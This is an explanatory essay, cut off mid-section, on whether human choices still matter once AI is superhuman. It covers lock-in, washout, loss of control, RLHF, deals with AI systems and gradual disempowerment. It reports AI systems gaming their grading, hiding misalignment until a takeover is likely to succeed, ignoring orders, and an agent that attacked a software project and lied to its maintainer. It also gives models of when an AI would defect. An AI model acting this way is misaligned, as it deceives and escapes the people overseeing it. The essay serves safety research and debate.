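# Do Human Choices Shape the Long-Run Future Once AI Is Superhuman?

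## What it means for a choice to shape the long-run future

Superhuman AI is AI that does almost all intellectual work better and more cheaply than people do. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether, once such systems exist, human choices could still make a lasting difference to the long-run future, meaning the course of civilisation over thousands to billions of years. Some expect AI systems to stop depending on human approval and payment. Others expect competition to produce results that nobody chose, or doubt that humanity has ever been able to choose a course collectively. A nearly opposite worry is that the people alive when superhuman AI arrives could fix conditions so firmly that everyone born later has little say.

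Suppose a government bans a type of AI weapon, a company holds back a new model for a year, or a voter in a close election picks the other candidate. Is the world different in a million years because of it, and could anyone have predicted in which direction? Almost any act changes the distant future somehow, because small disturbances spread. But a change that nobody could foresee can't help a person decide what to do. Steering the future requires foresight, because it means choosing among possible futures and acting to make the chosen one more likely.

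### Three conditions

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a three-part test in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. To shape the long-run future, a choice must have a path-dependent effect, meaning one that depends on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. The effect must last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that lifetime is long. It must also predictably change the expected value of the future (the average value of possible outcomes, weighted by probability), even very far ahead.

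One decision that probably passes is the US Congress's funding of the Space Guard Survey, a search for asteroids that could hit Earth. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, discusses it as a rare good case for longtermism, the view that in many decisions the best act is whatever is best for the far future. Congress could have spent the money on something else. Extinction is permanent. And anyone who thinks human survival good on balance knows which way the effect points. The survey mapped about 95% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, for $70 million. Such an asteroid strikes about once in 6,000 centuries, and Thorstad supposes a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected strike would end humanity. With somewhere between 10¹³ and 10⁵⁵ future lives at stake, he arrives at $7 or less per expected life. (His inputs actually multiply out to about $42,000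 at the bottom of that range. A future population ten times larger already brings the figure down to the several thousand dollars that it costs to save a life today.)

Most likely, no such asteroid was coming, and the survey changed only the catalogue of known asteroids. It shaped the future only by shifting the odds, which is all anyone can do in advance. Even then, the gain may be smaller than it looks. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. Preventing human extinction would then partly determine whether any civilisation occupies this region of space and partly determine which species does.

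The local effects of American bombing in Japan and Vietnam washed out. Thorstad reports that half a century later, researchers found no statistically significant differences between the most and least bombed areas in population, poverty or consumption, and that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. He adds that the atomic bombs also ended a major war, an effect these findings don't cover. Rome's sack of Carthage, by contrast, has had effects lasting more than two thousand years, but it is still hard to say whether they were good or bad.

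In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) doubts that any act available today has a predictable, non-negligible benefit after a billion years. If an act's intended effect has a chance w of washing out in each period, its chance of surviving n periods is (1 − w)ⁿ. With w at one half per century, the chance of surviving a million years is about 1 in 10³⁰¹⁰, and for a billion years the denominator has about three million zeros. Schwitzgebel also considers a much more favorable case, in which humanity survives the next 10,000 years, locks in good values, and afterwards faces only a 1% chance of washout per million years. The chance that the effect lasts a billion years is then about 0.004%. One vote among ten million has roughly a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, and Schwitzgebel thinks our confidence that any present act will lead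 to a trillion extra good lives should be many orders of magnitude lower than that.

These calculations assume that w stays constant. If it instead starts at 50% and halves every century, the chance of survival never drops below about 29%, however many centuries pass. Long-run survival therefore depends on whether the rate of washing out falls towards zero quickly enough. MacAskill thinks that it could, and compares history to a roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always ends up in one slot. The comparison shows that a period of flux can end, but it doesn't show that the current one will. Schwitzgebel accepts that AI might allow one generation to fix its values in place, but he doubts that creative and intelligent descendants would stay bound by them.

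Even if a choice had lasting effects, we might not know whether they would be good or bad. Schwitzgebel illustrates this with a deliberately perverse argument for nuclear war, which he doesn't endorse. With a 2% risk of extinction per century, humanity has a 13.3% chance of lasting 10,000 years. If a war had a 5% chance of killing everyone but scared the survivors into enough caution to reduce the risk to 1.9% per century, the chance of lasting that long would rise to 14.0%. Stories like this are easy to invent, and nobody has a good way to assess them.

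That warning is fair, but it is hard to apply selectively. MacAskill points out that an AI civilisation that displaced humanity would probably keep growing. Anyone who calls an AI takeover bad for the long run is therefore already comparing the value of two possible future civilisations, and can't dismiss every other such comparison as guesswork.

### Lock-in

If the rate of washing out does fall, it may fall at particular events. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in as an event before which the long-run outcome for some feature of the world is notably uncertain, and after which only a much smaller set of outcomes has a non-trivial probability. The probabilities are those that a hyper-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like ours. Human extinction counts as lock-in. So would a moment when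 independent groups set off to colonise space in different directions and global coordination became permanently infeasible.

It seems better to define lock-in by how improbable change is than as a state that society cannot leave. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) has a version of the second definition, in which key aspects of civilisation's future become almost impossible to change, but this leaves open for whom change is impossible. Rulers with a loyal robot army might be able to abolish their own regime at any time, yet never do so. Society can leave that state in the sense that somebody has the power to end it, but the regime still lasts. MacAskill regards such cases as central to what people mean by lock-in. Similarly, if AI officials were designed to dislike certain reforms, it would be unclear whether those reforms counted as options for them, but one could still ask how probable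 reform was.

A definition in terms of uncertainty also covers events that resolve some uncertainty about the long-run future without making any feature of the world permanent. Suppose either the United States or China comes to dominate the world after building superintelligence. The winner's system of government might later change dramatically, but which country won could still affect the far future.

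The definition draws no sharp line between notable and ordinary uncertainty, so lock-in shades into milder path dependence. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also concede that their wording doesn't distinguish a rash decision to impose one person's current idea of a good society from the settled view of a thoughtful society that has reflected for a long time and remains open to changing its mind. Lock-in doesn't have to be eternal. Finnveden and his co-authors count value lock-in that ends in a meeting with alien competitors, provided that it has lasted at least millions of years and made a substantial difference to how valuable the future is. They therefore already allow for the economist Robin Hanson's objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth would face such competitors in roughly a billion years, which is true if the aliens exist.

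### How human choices could fail to matter

People who say that human choices won't matter can mean that the long-run future will be the same whatever anyone chooses, that AI systems will make the choices, or that only people living early on will be able to choose.

If all paths converge, the long-run future will be the same whatever anyone does now. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list several ways this could happen. Humanity might be almost certain to die out within a million years. Darwinian pressure might push intelligent life towards maximal reproduction, leading to an evolutionary future, one that competition produces and almost no one would have chosen. Or moral reflection might lead everybody to the same goal. Present choices would also have no lasting influence if society kept changing forever, because early differences would be lost. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that people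 could feasibly stabilise society in many different forms, so a great deal depends on what happens early. They mostly leave aside how likely this is.

Someone can face convergence without knowing it. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) describes a campaigner who gives a bill even odds of passing the city council. The councillors may be undecided. Or the mayor may have already decided, and most councillors will follow, but the campaigner doesn't know which way. The odds are the same in both cases, but lobbying looks far more promising if the councillors are undecided.

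The essay turns this into a simple model, which assumes that a unit of effort shifts the log-odds of an outcome (the logarithm of the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by a small fixed amount α. The probability p then moves by about αp(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and tiny when p is near zero or one. For someone unsure of p, the expected shift is α[m(1 − m) − v], where m and v are the mean and variance of p under their beliefs. A person certain that p is 0.5 expects a shift of 0.25α. A person who thinks p is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.99 expects 0.0099α, about a twenty-fifth as much.

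The essay applies the model to the chance that civilisation, if it survives, reaches a mostly great future. Allowing for uncertainty about that chance cuts the expected effect of effort by about 60%, which still leaves about 40%. The figure depends on a best guess that nobody can check, and it assumes that α is the same for easy and hopeless cases.

On the view that AI systems will make the choices, the future could still go in different directions, and it matters which one it takes, but people don't decide. Human decisions made before the handover could still matter a lot, since people would have chosen which systems to build and what goals to train into them, but later ones would not.

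*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) describes the Value Lock-In view, on which some technology, most likely AI, will let the agents alive at the time keep their values in force indefinitely. People born later would have almost no influence. Some choices made before lock-in would matter more than any that earlier generations faced, because nobody could undo them afterwards. It can therefore be true both that human choices will stop mattering and that they have never mattered so much, since the two claims apply to people living at different times.

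Living at a pivotal time isn't enough to give someone influence, though. MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, which depends on what the person knows. A hunter-gatherer who unknowingly had a chance to set the course of the whole human future would have lived at a pivotal time but had no such influence. MacAskill also gives an argument for expecting our successors to have more influence than we do. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper illustrates it with a rich, well-educated altruist in Europe in 1600, who could not have known about the best opportunities to shape the long-run future. Influence has grown since then, so perhaps it will keep growing. But this extrapolation assumes that later people will still be able to act on what they know, and early lock-in would remove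 that ability.

In 2020 MacAskill thought it quite unlikely that the present is the most influential time. By 2025 he expected about a third of the variance in the future's value to disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. That is a large share for a single century, but it is a personal estimate that he does not derive from a formal model.

### Losing control, and who loses it

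Loss of control means that people can no longer change what AI systems, or the institutions that run on them, bring about. Usage of the term varies. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), applies it to AI systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed existing definitions for *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) and found no consensus solid enough for policymakers to use. Apollo reserves the label "strict" for events that are maximally severe and permanent. Over a million years, permanence matters most, although a temporary loss could lead to a permanent one.

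People might lose control to AI suddenly, in an overt takeover, or gradually, over years. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also describes a mixture, in which threats and weaknesses build up until a trigger causes a sudden loss of control. In the gradual case, known as gradual disempowerment, people lose influence in small steps as AI replaces them in economies, states and culture. Before a sudden loss, there is a last moment when somebody could act, even if nobody recognises it. In a gradual loss, each step may look sensible and reversible when people take it, and there may be no obvious point to stop.

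The cause of a loss of control is separate from its speed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes passive from active loss, following the International AI Safety Report. In passive loss, people delegate important decisions because competitors do or because they trust the systems, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. In active loss, AI systems get around or oppose human oversight, which could happen suddenly or over many years.

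The claim that humans will still shape the future is also incomplete unless it specifies which humans. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. On this definition, some people can have control while others have lost it. A small group that ruled through obedient AI systems would have a great deal of control, and the rest of humanity very little. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, for instance when a group can no longer come together to choose goals.

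### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Nobody can observe the long-run future, so all the evidence about it is indirect. Theory can show what is possible and what follows from given assumptions. For example, *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, builds two models that compare efforts to improve the far future with efforts to improve the near future, allowing for how hard it is to make a predictable difference far ahead. But theory can't supply the inputs to such models, such as the washout rate w.

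History includes examples of choices that lasted or faded, but the record covers only a few thousand years. Throughout that time, rulers died, rivals invaded and inventions upset the existing order, and advanced AI might change those conditions. There is even less evidence about long-range forecasting. Thorstad found only a few studies of how well people predict 20 to 30 years ahead, and none covering centuries outside narrow scientific fields.

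Researchers can learn from experiments what present AI systems do under test, such as whether a model tries to evade its overseers. These results bear mostly on active loss of control, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* covers only loss of control that comes from power-seeking. Laboratory tests are poorly suited to studying people who willingly hand over decisions a few at a time. Researchers need records of how people use AI, kept over years, to study that.

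## Why human approval, payment and punishment might stop influencing AI

People influence AI systems today roughly as employers influence staff. They can approve or disapprove of the work, offer something in return, and get rid of a worker who misbehaves. Approval can guide an AI only if people can judge what it does. Payment works only if people have something the AI wants, and a threat works only if they can carry it out. Superhuman AI could undermine all three conditions, even if nobody decided to give up control.

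### Approval as a training signal

One way developers use human approval to shape a model's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique the researcher Paul Christiano helped invent at OpenAI. People rate a model's answers, and training then adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. This gives people more direct control over a model than employers have over their employees. In an interview with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that a training update directly changes the parameters that produce an answer, whereas praise and punishment affect a person only through that person's own reactions.

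But training can reward only what raters notice. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gave an early account of where this could lead. Someone trying to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can test many approaches and keep whichever ones work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. There are similar gaps between reported and actual crime, and between wealth on paper and real control over resources. Christiano expects machine learning to widen these gaps because it can search an enormous number of strategies for improving whatever people measure.

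At first, people would notice the problem and improve their measures. As the systems grew more complex, that job would become too hard for human reasoning, and people would leave it to trial and error as well. Christiano imagines companies whose profits come mostly from manipulation and theft, police forces that suppress complaints to create a false sense of security, and advisers who persuade investors that their money is changing the world when it isn't. All of this could happen even if no AI wanted power. People would keep giving approval, and ratings might even rise, but the ratings would become a worse and worse measure of what people would want if they understood the situation.

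The essay describes a scenario without giving dates or probabilities. Christiano concedes that its early stages would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying, and that people could reasonably argue about whether the AI systems' purposes were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. The difference would be that people lost any realistic way to correct them.

Christiano returned to the problem at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. As Field reports in *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described RLHF as a temporary fix, because it rewards a system for scoring well rather than for helping, and they warned that systems are learning to game their grading. Hinton compared human supervisors to a five-year-old in charge of a very tough adult. Christiano's example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running Anthropic's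 Claude attacked a real software project and lied to the person who maintained it. The agent was willing to deceive someone who was in the way of its task, but the maintainer wasn't grading it, so the case is only indirect evidence about whether systems would deceive the people who rate them.

Carlsmith told Patel that no AI company plans to rely on RLHF alone. Developers also hope to use AI to help people judge work they couldn't assess unaided, and to learn about a system's motives from its internal workings. Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) he gives no single current approach more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence. The hope, he says, is that AI systems will work out a solution themselves while they are becoming superhuman.

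### Reward that forms goals and reward that buys behaviour

A salesperson on commission works harder because she expects the money. Reward in AI training can work differently, because the system may never think about the reward. The reward determines how the system's parameters change, and therefore what goals it has when training ends. An incentive stops working once people can no longer deliver it, but goals formed in training may last, even in an AI too powerful to pay or punish. People born after the training would then have a say only if those goals included listening to them.

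Training is far from certain to produce the goals developers intend. Patel compares it to raising a child, arguing that a boy who learns not to hit his siblings doesn't grow up to shoot strangers. Carlsmith replies with a deliberately silly analogy in which an adult wakes up as the captive of Nazi children who are training him to be a good Nazi. He can understand their rulebook perfectly and follow it without adopting its values. Patel objects that an AI starts training more like a toddler than an adult with settled values. Carlsmith largely accepts this, and thinks much of the hope lies in never having a system that already has very different values, understands its situation and is working against its own training.

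Much depends on whether an AI develops good goals before it is able to fake them. In 2019, Christiano saw reasons for both hope and worry. Training changes a system gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right aims while it is still too simple to gain anything by pretending. Later, though, a slightly stronger drive for influence could improve its scores as much as a slightly better grasp of the intended goal. A system that wanted influence would have strong reason to perform well while people were still in charge, so raters would see the same good work from it as from a system with the intended goal.

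Training might also make an AI want the reward itself, such as human approval or a number in a log. Approval would then be another incentive people could use for as long as they controlled its source. But an AI that wanted reward over a long period might prefer to control the source itself. Carlsmith lists other motives that training could produce by accident, including curiosity, a desire to survive, and a slightly wrong idea of helpfulness. Patel answers that anyone can make a bad outcome feel more likely by listing the ways it could happen. That is a fair objection to treating the list as evidence of danger, but Carlsmith offers it mainly to give some idea of what the motives might be, and he adds that much of the worry comes from not knowing what they are.

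### Payment and trade

AI systems don't own property today, and when they trade, they generally trade for people. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents with $100 each to spend negotiated sales of employees' belongings. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

Researchers have also tried paying a model. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. They let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do, and in some cases offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude took the deal over 75% of the time, but offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering a chance to take its objections to Fish. One test of an old model can't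 show what later systems will want, but it suggests that money isn't automatically an incentive for an AI.

Katja Grace (2023) thinks ants could do useful work for us, and that we don't trade with them because we can't communicate with them. She is responding to the argument that superhuman AI wouldn't trade with us, just as we don't trade with ants. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. Grace guesses that $5 a day would hire them, and that they could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria. They would be even better at cleaning the insides of pipes. We can't force ants to do this work, and we can't hire them because we have no way to tell them what we want or that we would pay. An AI could tell us what it wanted and what it would pay. Even a person with no useful skills could agree to get out of the way, which would save the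 AI the trouble of removing them.

Grace concedes that AI systems will probably be able to do everything people do eventually, and that we would then be less useful to them than ants could be to us. But she sees no reason for this to happen at the same time as AI becomes very powerful, so people might keep some niche uses for a while.

Her argument shows that a huge gap in power doesn't by itself end trade, but the terms could still be terrible. Someone whose only service is to move aside can charge no more than it would cost to push them, and that cost falls as the other side gets stronger. Nobody can seize ants' labour, which also protects them. But superhuman AI might care much more about land, energy and computers, which a stronger party can take.

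### Sanctions and shutdown

Developers can retrain a model, withdraw it or switch it off, because they control the computers it runs on. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers a misaligned AI, one with a goal its developers didn't intend, in this case making paperclips. If it openly started making them while humans still controlled it, its developers would quickly modify it or shut it down.

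To carry out such a threat, people have to notice the misbehaviour, give an order that takes effect and then manage without the system. Dependence on the system could be enough to make that last step impossible. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined delegating work to 100 billion AI employees. By that stage, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

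Orders might also stop taking effect. *What failure looks like* describes a scenario in which military leaders give automated forces an order and the forces ignore it. The leaders panic and respond strongly, but their response depends on the same automated institutions and may fail in the same way. Commenting on the essay, Carl Shulman warns readers against imagining a gentle outcome. By then, he argues, all effective armies would be robotic, and humanity couldn't fight back even if it were united.

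In a lecture quoted in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), Christiano defines an AI takeover as a world where AI systems are in charge and anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. His personal estimate is a roughly 50% chance of this within three years if development continues as fast as possible.

A threat also fails if the AI expects the punishment whatever it does. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) says that an early AI system that hides its misalignment should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete. If its developers are going to retire it anyway, the threat of retirement gives it no reason to behave.

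### The price of cooperation

Payment and punishment can lose their hold together, for the same reason. Suppose an AI cooperates as long as

R ≥ pV + (1 − p)F,

where R is the value to the AI of the deal it gets for cooperating, p is its chance of success if it defects, V is what it would gain by succeeding, and F is the result of failing. The following numbers are only an illustration. Let V be 100 and R be 20. If failure costs nothing (F = 0), the AI cooperates as long as p is no higher than 0.20. If people can impose a punishment worth −50, cooperation holds up to about p = 0.47.

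| Chance of success, p | Smallest sufficient deal if F = 0 | Smallest sufficient deal if F = −50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20 | 0 (the threat is enough) |
| 0.50 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.80 | 80 | 70 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 92.5 |

If the AI has a 95% chance of success, it will cooperate only for a deal worth at least 92.5, nearly everything it could take. Making the punishment ten times harsher would lower that only to 70, because the AI has a 5% chance of being punished. As p approaches one, the effect of the punishment approaches zero and the deal the AI requires approaches V.

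The AI's goals are the same throughout the table. An AI could cooperate reliably for years and then defect because its prospects had improved, as the influence-seeking systems do in the second half of Christiano's essay. Its good behavior in the years when p was low is therefore weak evidence of what it will do when p is high.

People may have some influence even over an AI that could in fact win, because its choices depend on how likely it thinks it is to win. Forethought notes that an AI might suspect that an apparent opportunity was a test, or that monitors were watching. But that uncertainty is likely to shrink as AI systems get better at judging their situation.

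The inequality also assumes that people will keep their side of the deal. Cleo Nardo's *A very simple model of AI dealmaking* (2025) drops that assumption. In its example, an AI wants exactly seventeen tungsten cubes on the moon on Christmas Day 2100, and people promise to put them there if it behaves until 2030. The simplest version assumes that inspectors make no mistakes and that whoever ends up in power is certain to be able to deliver the cubes. The AI then does better by complying only if it thinks people are more likely to keep their promise than a takeover is to succeed. If inspectors wrongly fail one in ten well-behaved AIs, an AI that sees a takeover as more than 90% likely to succeed does better by attempting one, even if it fully trusts the promise.

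Nardo separates this calculation from habits that the AI learned in training, such as keeping promises. The probability of compliance in the model is σ(Λ + βΔ), where σ converts any number into a probability. Δ is how much complying improves the AI's chance of reaching its goal, Λ is its trained leaning towards compliance, and β is how strongly it pursues the goal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Λ is 4 and defiance would raise the AI's chance of success by 40 percentage points, so that Δ is −0.4. The AI then complies about 97% of the time if β is 1, but about 2% of the time if β is 20. Trained habits can thus keep an AI complying after the incentive to comply is gone, but an AI that pursues its goal single-mindedly enough will override them, and keeping it compliant would require a different goal.

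### AI systems that care about people

An AI that cared about people for their own sake would have no reason to defect even if it were sure to succeed, because it would see a world in which people had lost out as a bad result. V would then be low or negative, and a high p would not be dangerous. Carlsmith (2025) has a similar aim in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, which is to give an AI motives that prevent it from going rogue even when it could get away with it. He starts with an AI that follows instructions when going rogue isn't a real option.

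Developers can't let an AI take over the world, see what it does and then correct it. They have to train it in those other situations and hope that the lesson carries over to the dangerous ones, which is hard to ensure.

Today's AI systems mostly seem nice. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree about how much that shows, and about how well future AI systems, far more numerous and capable than people, would treat us. Current behaviour is some evidence that training can instil decent habits. It is weaker evidence about systems that no longer need human goodwill, because an AI that planned to behave well only while it needed people would probably seem nice now too.

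If training did succeed, people would keep their influence because AI systems chose to give it to them. Patel doesn't find that kind of dependence very unusual. He expects the US government to protect him because of its institutions and incentives, whatever its officials' motives. Carlsmith agrees that institutions might help, but in a world where police and courts are automated and people struggle to understand what is happening, the institutions would also depend on the motives of AI systems.

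### Goals that are cheap to satisfy

The AI in the worked example requires a large offer to cooperate, partly because it values power in proportion to how much it gets. An AI like that with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would stay loyal only if offered more than half of it. Many possible AIs would settle for much less. Redwood Research suggests that some might want only their own well-being, or care about a near-term cause such as animal welfare. Others might like paperclips without caring much whether they got a million or a trillion.

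Forethought proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse about wealth. It suggests the formula u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and u is how much the AI values that wealth. The value never rises above 1, and it reaches about 0.9806 at $394. If the AI sees a 50% chance of winning a rebellion and a 51% chance of being paid for cooperating, rebelling is worth 0.50 and cooperating is worth 0.51 × 0.9806, which is just over 0.50. The AI would therefore choose the offer of $394 over a 50% chance of gaining the universe. Spread over time, $394 comes to about 10 cents a day. Even an AI 10,000 times less risk-averse would need only about $3.94 million.

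This is a huge improvement on half the universe, and it leaves developers plenty of room for error. But the AI still has to think it is more likely to be paid than to win. If it sees a 95% chance of winning and a 90% chance of being paid, no sum is large enough, because a 90% chance of even unlimited wealth is worth only 0.90 to it. Forethought accepts that the scheme won't work on AI systems that are nearly certain to win. The scheme also relies on training to produce the right attitude to risk. Forethought is cautiously optimistic about that, because many degrees of risk aversion would work and developers can reward risk aversion accurately.

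### Many AI systems checking one another

A single AI might find it easy to defect, but perhaps not if it had to contend with a thousand others. Patel suggests that many companies could train their own AIs, and that the well-behaved ones would keep the others in check. Carlsmith replies that this assumes somebody has managed to train a well-behaved one. If nobody has, the AIs limit each other's power but none of them acts for people. The companies could easily all fail at this, because they use similar methods and one might even steal another's model.

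Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that AI systems might restrain themselves even if none of them cared about people. His model assumes AIs that aim only to acquire things. If people can move from one AI to another, the AIs have to compete for them, which keeps any one AI from taking everything. If people are trapped with a single AI, it still gains by leaving them enough to stay productive, much as a dictator who lives off taxes benefits from a working economy.

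Both parts of the argument assume that human output is worth having. It may well be for early AI systems, but it may not be for superhuman ones. An AI that could get more work than people do from the same land and energy would have no reason to compete for people or keep them productive.

Rival AI systems might also find it easier to deal with one another than with us. DiGiovanni suggests in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* that advanced AI systems might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. These systems could then settle their disputes without fighting, and people might have no part in the settlement.

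### Legal rights and credible deals

At the moment, an AI that wants something its developers don't want has no lawful way to get it. The law professor Peter Salib, whom Transformer interviewed, argues that this pushes a capable AI towards seizing power. He would let AI systems own property and make contracts, as companies already do, whether or not they are conscious. In the inequality, these rights would raise R by letting an AI keep what it earned, and would make promises to it easier to believe. They wouldn't lower p, and might even raise it if an AI built up enough wealth. A contract protects the weaker side only while somebody is able and willing to enforce it, so rights for AI do little to protect people later, when they are the weaker side.

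Deals look more promising with AI systems that couldn't take over. Redwood Research concentrates on those with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI might agree to reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research or report security flaws. In return, its developers would donate money to a foundation with trustees who represent the AI's interests, since an AI can't yet enforce a contract. Most of the money would stay invested until better tools could show whether the AI had kept the agreement.

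The main obstacle to a deal is trust, because the AI can't be sure that people will pay, and people can't check its promise never to attempt a takeover. Researchers routinely deceive AI systems in tests, so an AI has good reason to suspect that any generous offer is another test. Lukas Finnveden, now at Redwood Research, and two colleagues at Forethought have proposed that companies mark genuine offers with an "honest" label that they never misuse, and compensate AI systems that they have deceived for safety testing. Transformer also describes how a deal could backfire. An offer of $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming might teach an AI to scheme and keep the evidence to sell.

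Offers of payment wouldn't restrain an AI that was already confident of winning a conflict with humans, and Redwood Research doesn't expect them to. The offers are meant to get help from earlier AIs that might still accept a deal. If one of these AIs revealed that it was misaligned, developers would learn what had gone wrong in its training. They could then try to give its successors better goals before those successors became too powerful to bargain with.

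## What happens to human influence when economies and states no longer need human work

People could lose their influence over the future even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A company could replace its staff with AI workers, and a government could replace its tax officials and soldiers, without any AI seeking power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that many decisions like these could leave humanity permanently unable to command resources or affect what happens.

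### Why institutions serve people

Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, though not reliably and not to everyone. They do this partly because people control them directly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, so they damage themselves if they treat people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than direct control. This need is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

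A person can buy a coffee because she earns wages, and because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages too. Payment for labour has made up around 60% of US GDP for over a century. If AI did the work instead, most people would lose the income that lets them influence what businesses produce. Businesses would still have customers, since they could sell to one another, to governments and to whoever owned the AI. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that grows quickly while putting almost all its effort into computing infrastructure and calculations that have nothing to do with human needs.

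Competition pushes firms to replace workers with AI. They can copy an AI worker cheaply, whereas a person takes years to train, and minimum wages and payroll taxes apply only to the person. Expecting automation can also speed it up, because if students and employers stop investing in skills that AI will probably soon have, people will become less useful before the AI arrives.

Governments have had similar reasons to look after their citizens. A government that needs skilled workers will build schools, and one that depends on taxes benefits when people earn well. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who come from the population and may refuse to fire on it. Automated forces would remove that chance of refusal, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a revolt before it began. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them, draft laws and interpret laws.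 According to *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, officials might also no longer understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them.

Culture is a less obvious case. Ideologies, songs and customs have so far needed human minds to spread, so a movement that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write and pass on ideas too. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the spreading, so it offers only limited evidence of what a culture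 spread mainly by AI would be like.

### How one loss leads to another

If companies stop paying people, the state could tax the companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people more dependent on the state just as the state becomes less dependent on them, because citizens who used to fund the government would live on its payments. Similarly, a government that protected people from manipulative AI media would gain power over what they hear. Giving voters more direct power would help them control the state, but it would also make policy more vulnerable to anyone who could shape public opinion. Companies that profited from automation could also spend some of those profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

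A remedy could backfire in this way, but it wouldn't necessarily. In many democracies, pensioners live largely on public money, and politicians still compete hard for their votes. But those states do need other people's work, so they don't show what would happen if nobody's work were needed.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for combining a gradual loss of human influence with uninterrupted progress in AI. Mass unemployment would anger voters, perhaps while they could still remove a government, and a backlash could interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because countries that gave up its economic benefits would fall behind the others. The outcome is hard to predict, and 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely gradual disempowerment is. It also mentions that advanced AI might help people deal with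 the problem.

People might become richer than they are today and still lose influence, because nearly all the growth goes elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet even basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Which outcome is more likely depends partly on what happens to wages.

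### Wages when computing can replace any worker

In *We Won't be Missed*, Yale economist Restrepo (2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to turn computing into every kind of useful work. He assumes that markets are competitive, that the total supply of computing grows without limit, and that replacing any worker takes a finite amount of computing, even for physical work or therapy. AI doesn't have to take over every job in the model, since automating some might take more computing than the work is worth.

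Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, and live performance probably isn't. AI eventually does all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it. If people alone did some of this work, the amount done would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and it would hold the whole economy back. It would then be worth using some of the growing supply of computing to do that work.

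This limits what a worker can earn. If c is the computing needed to replace one worker and A is the value of the output from one more unit of computing, then the wage W satisfies

W ≤ A × c.

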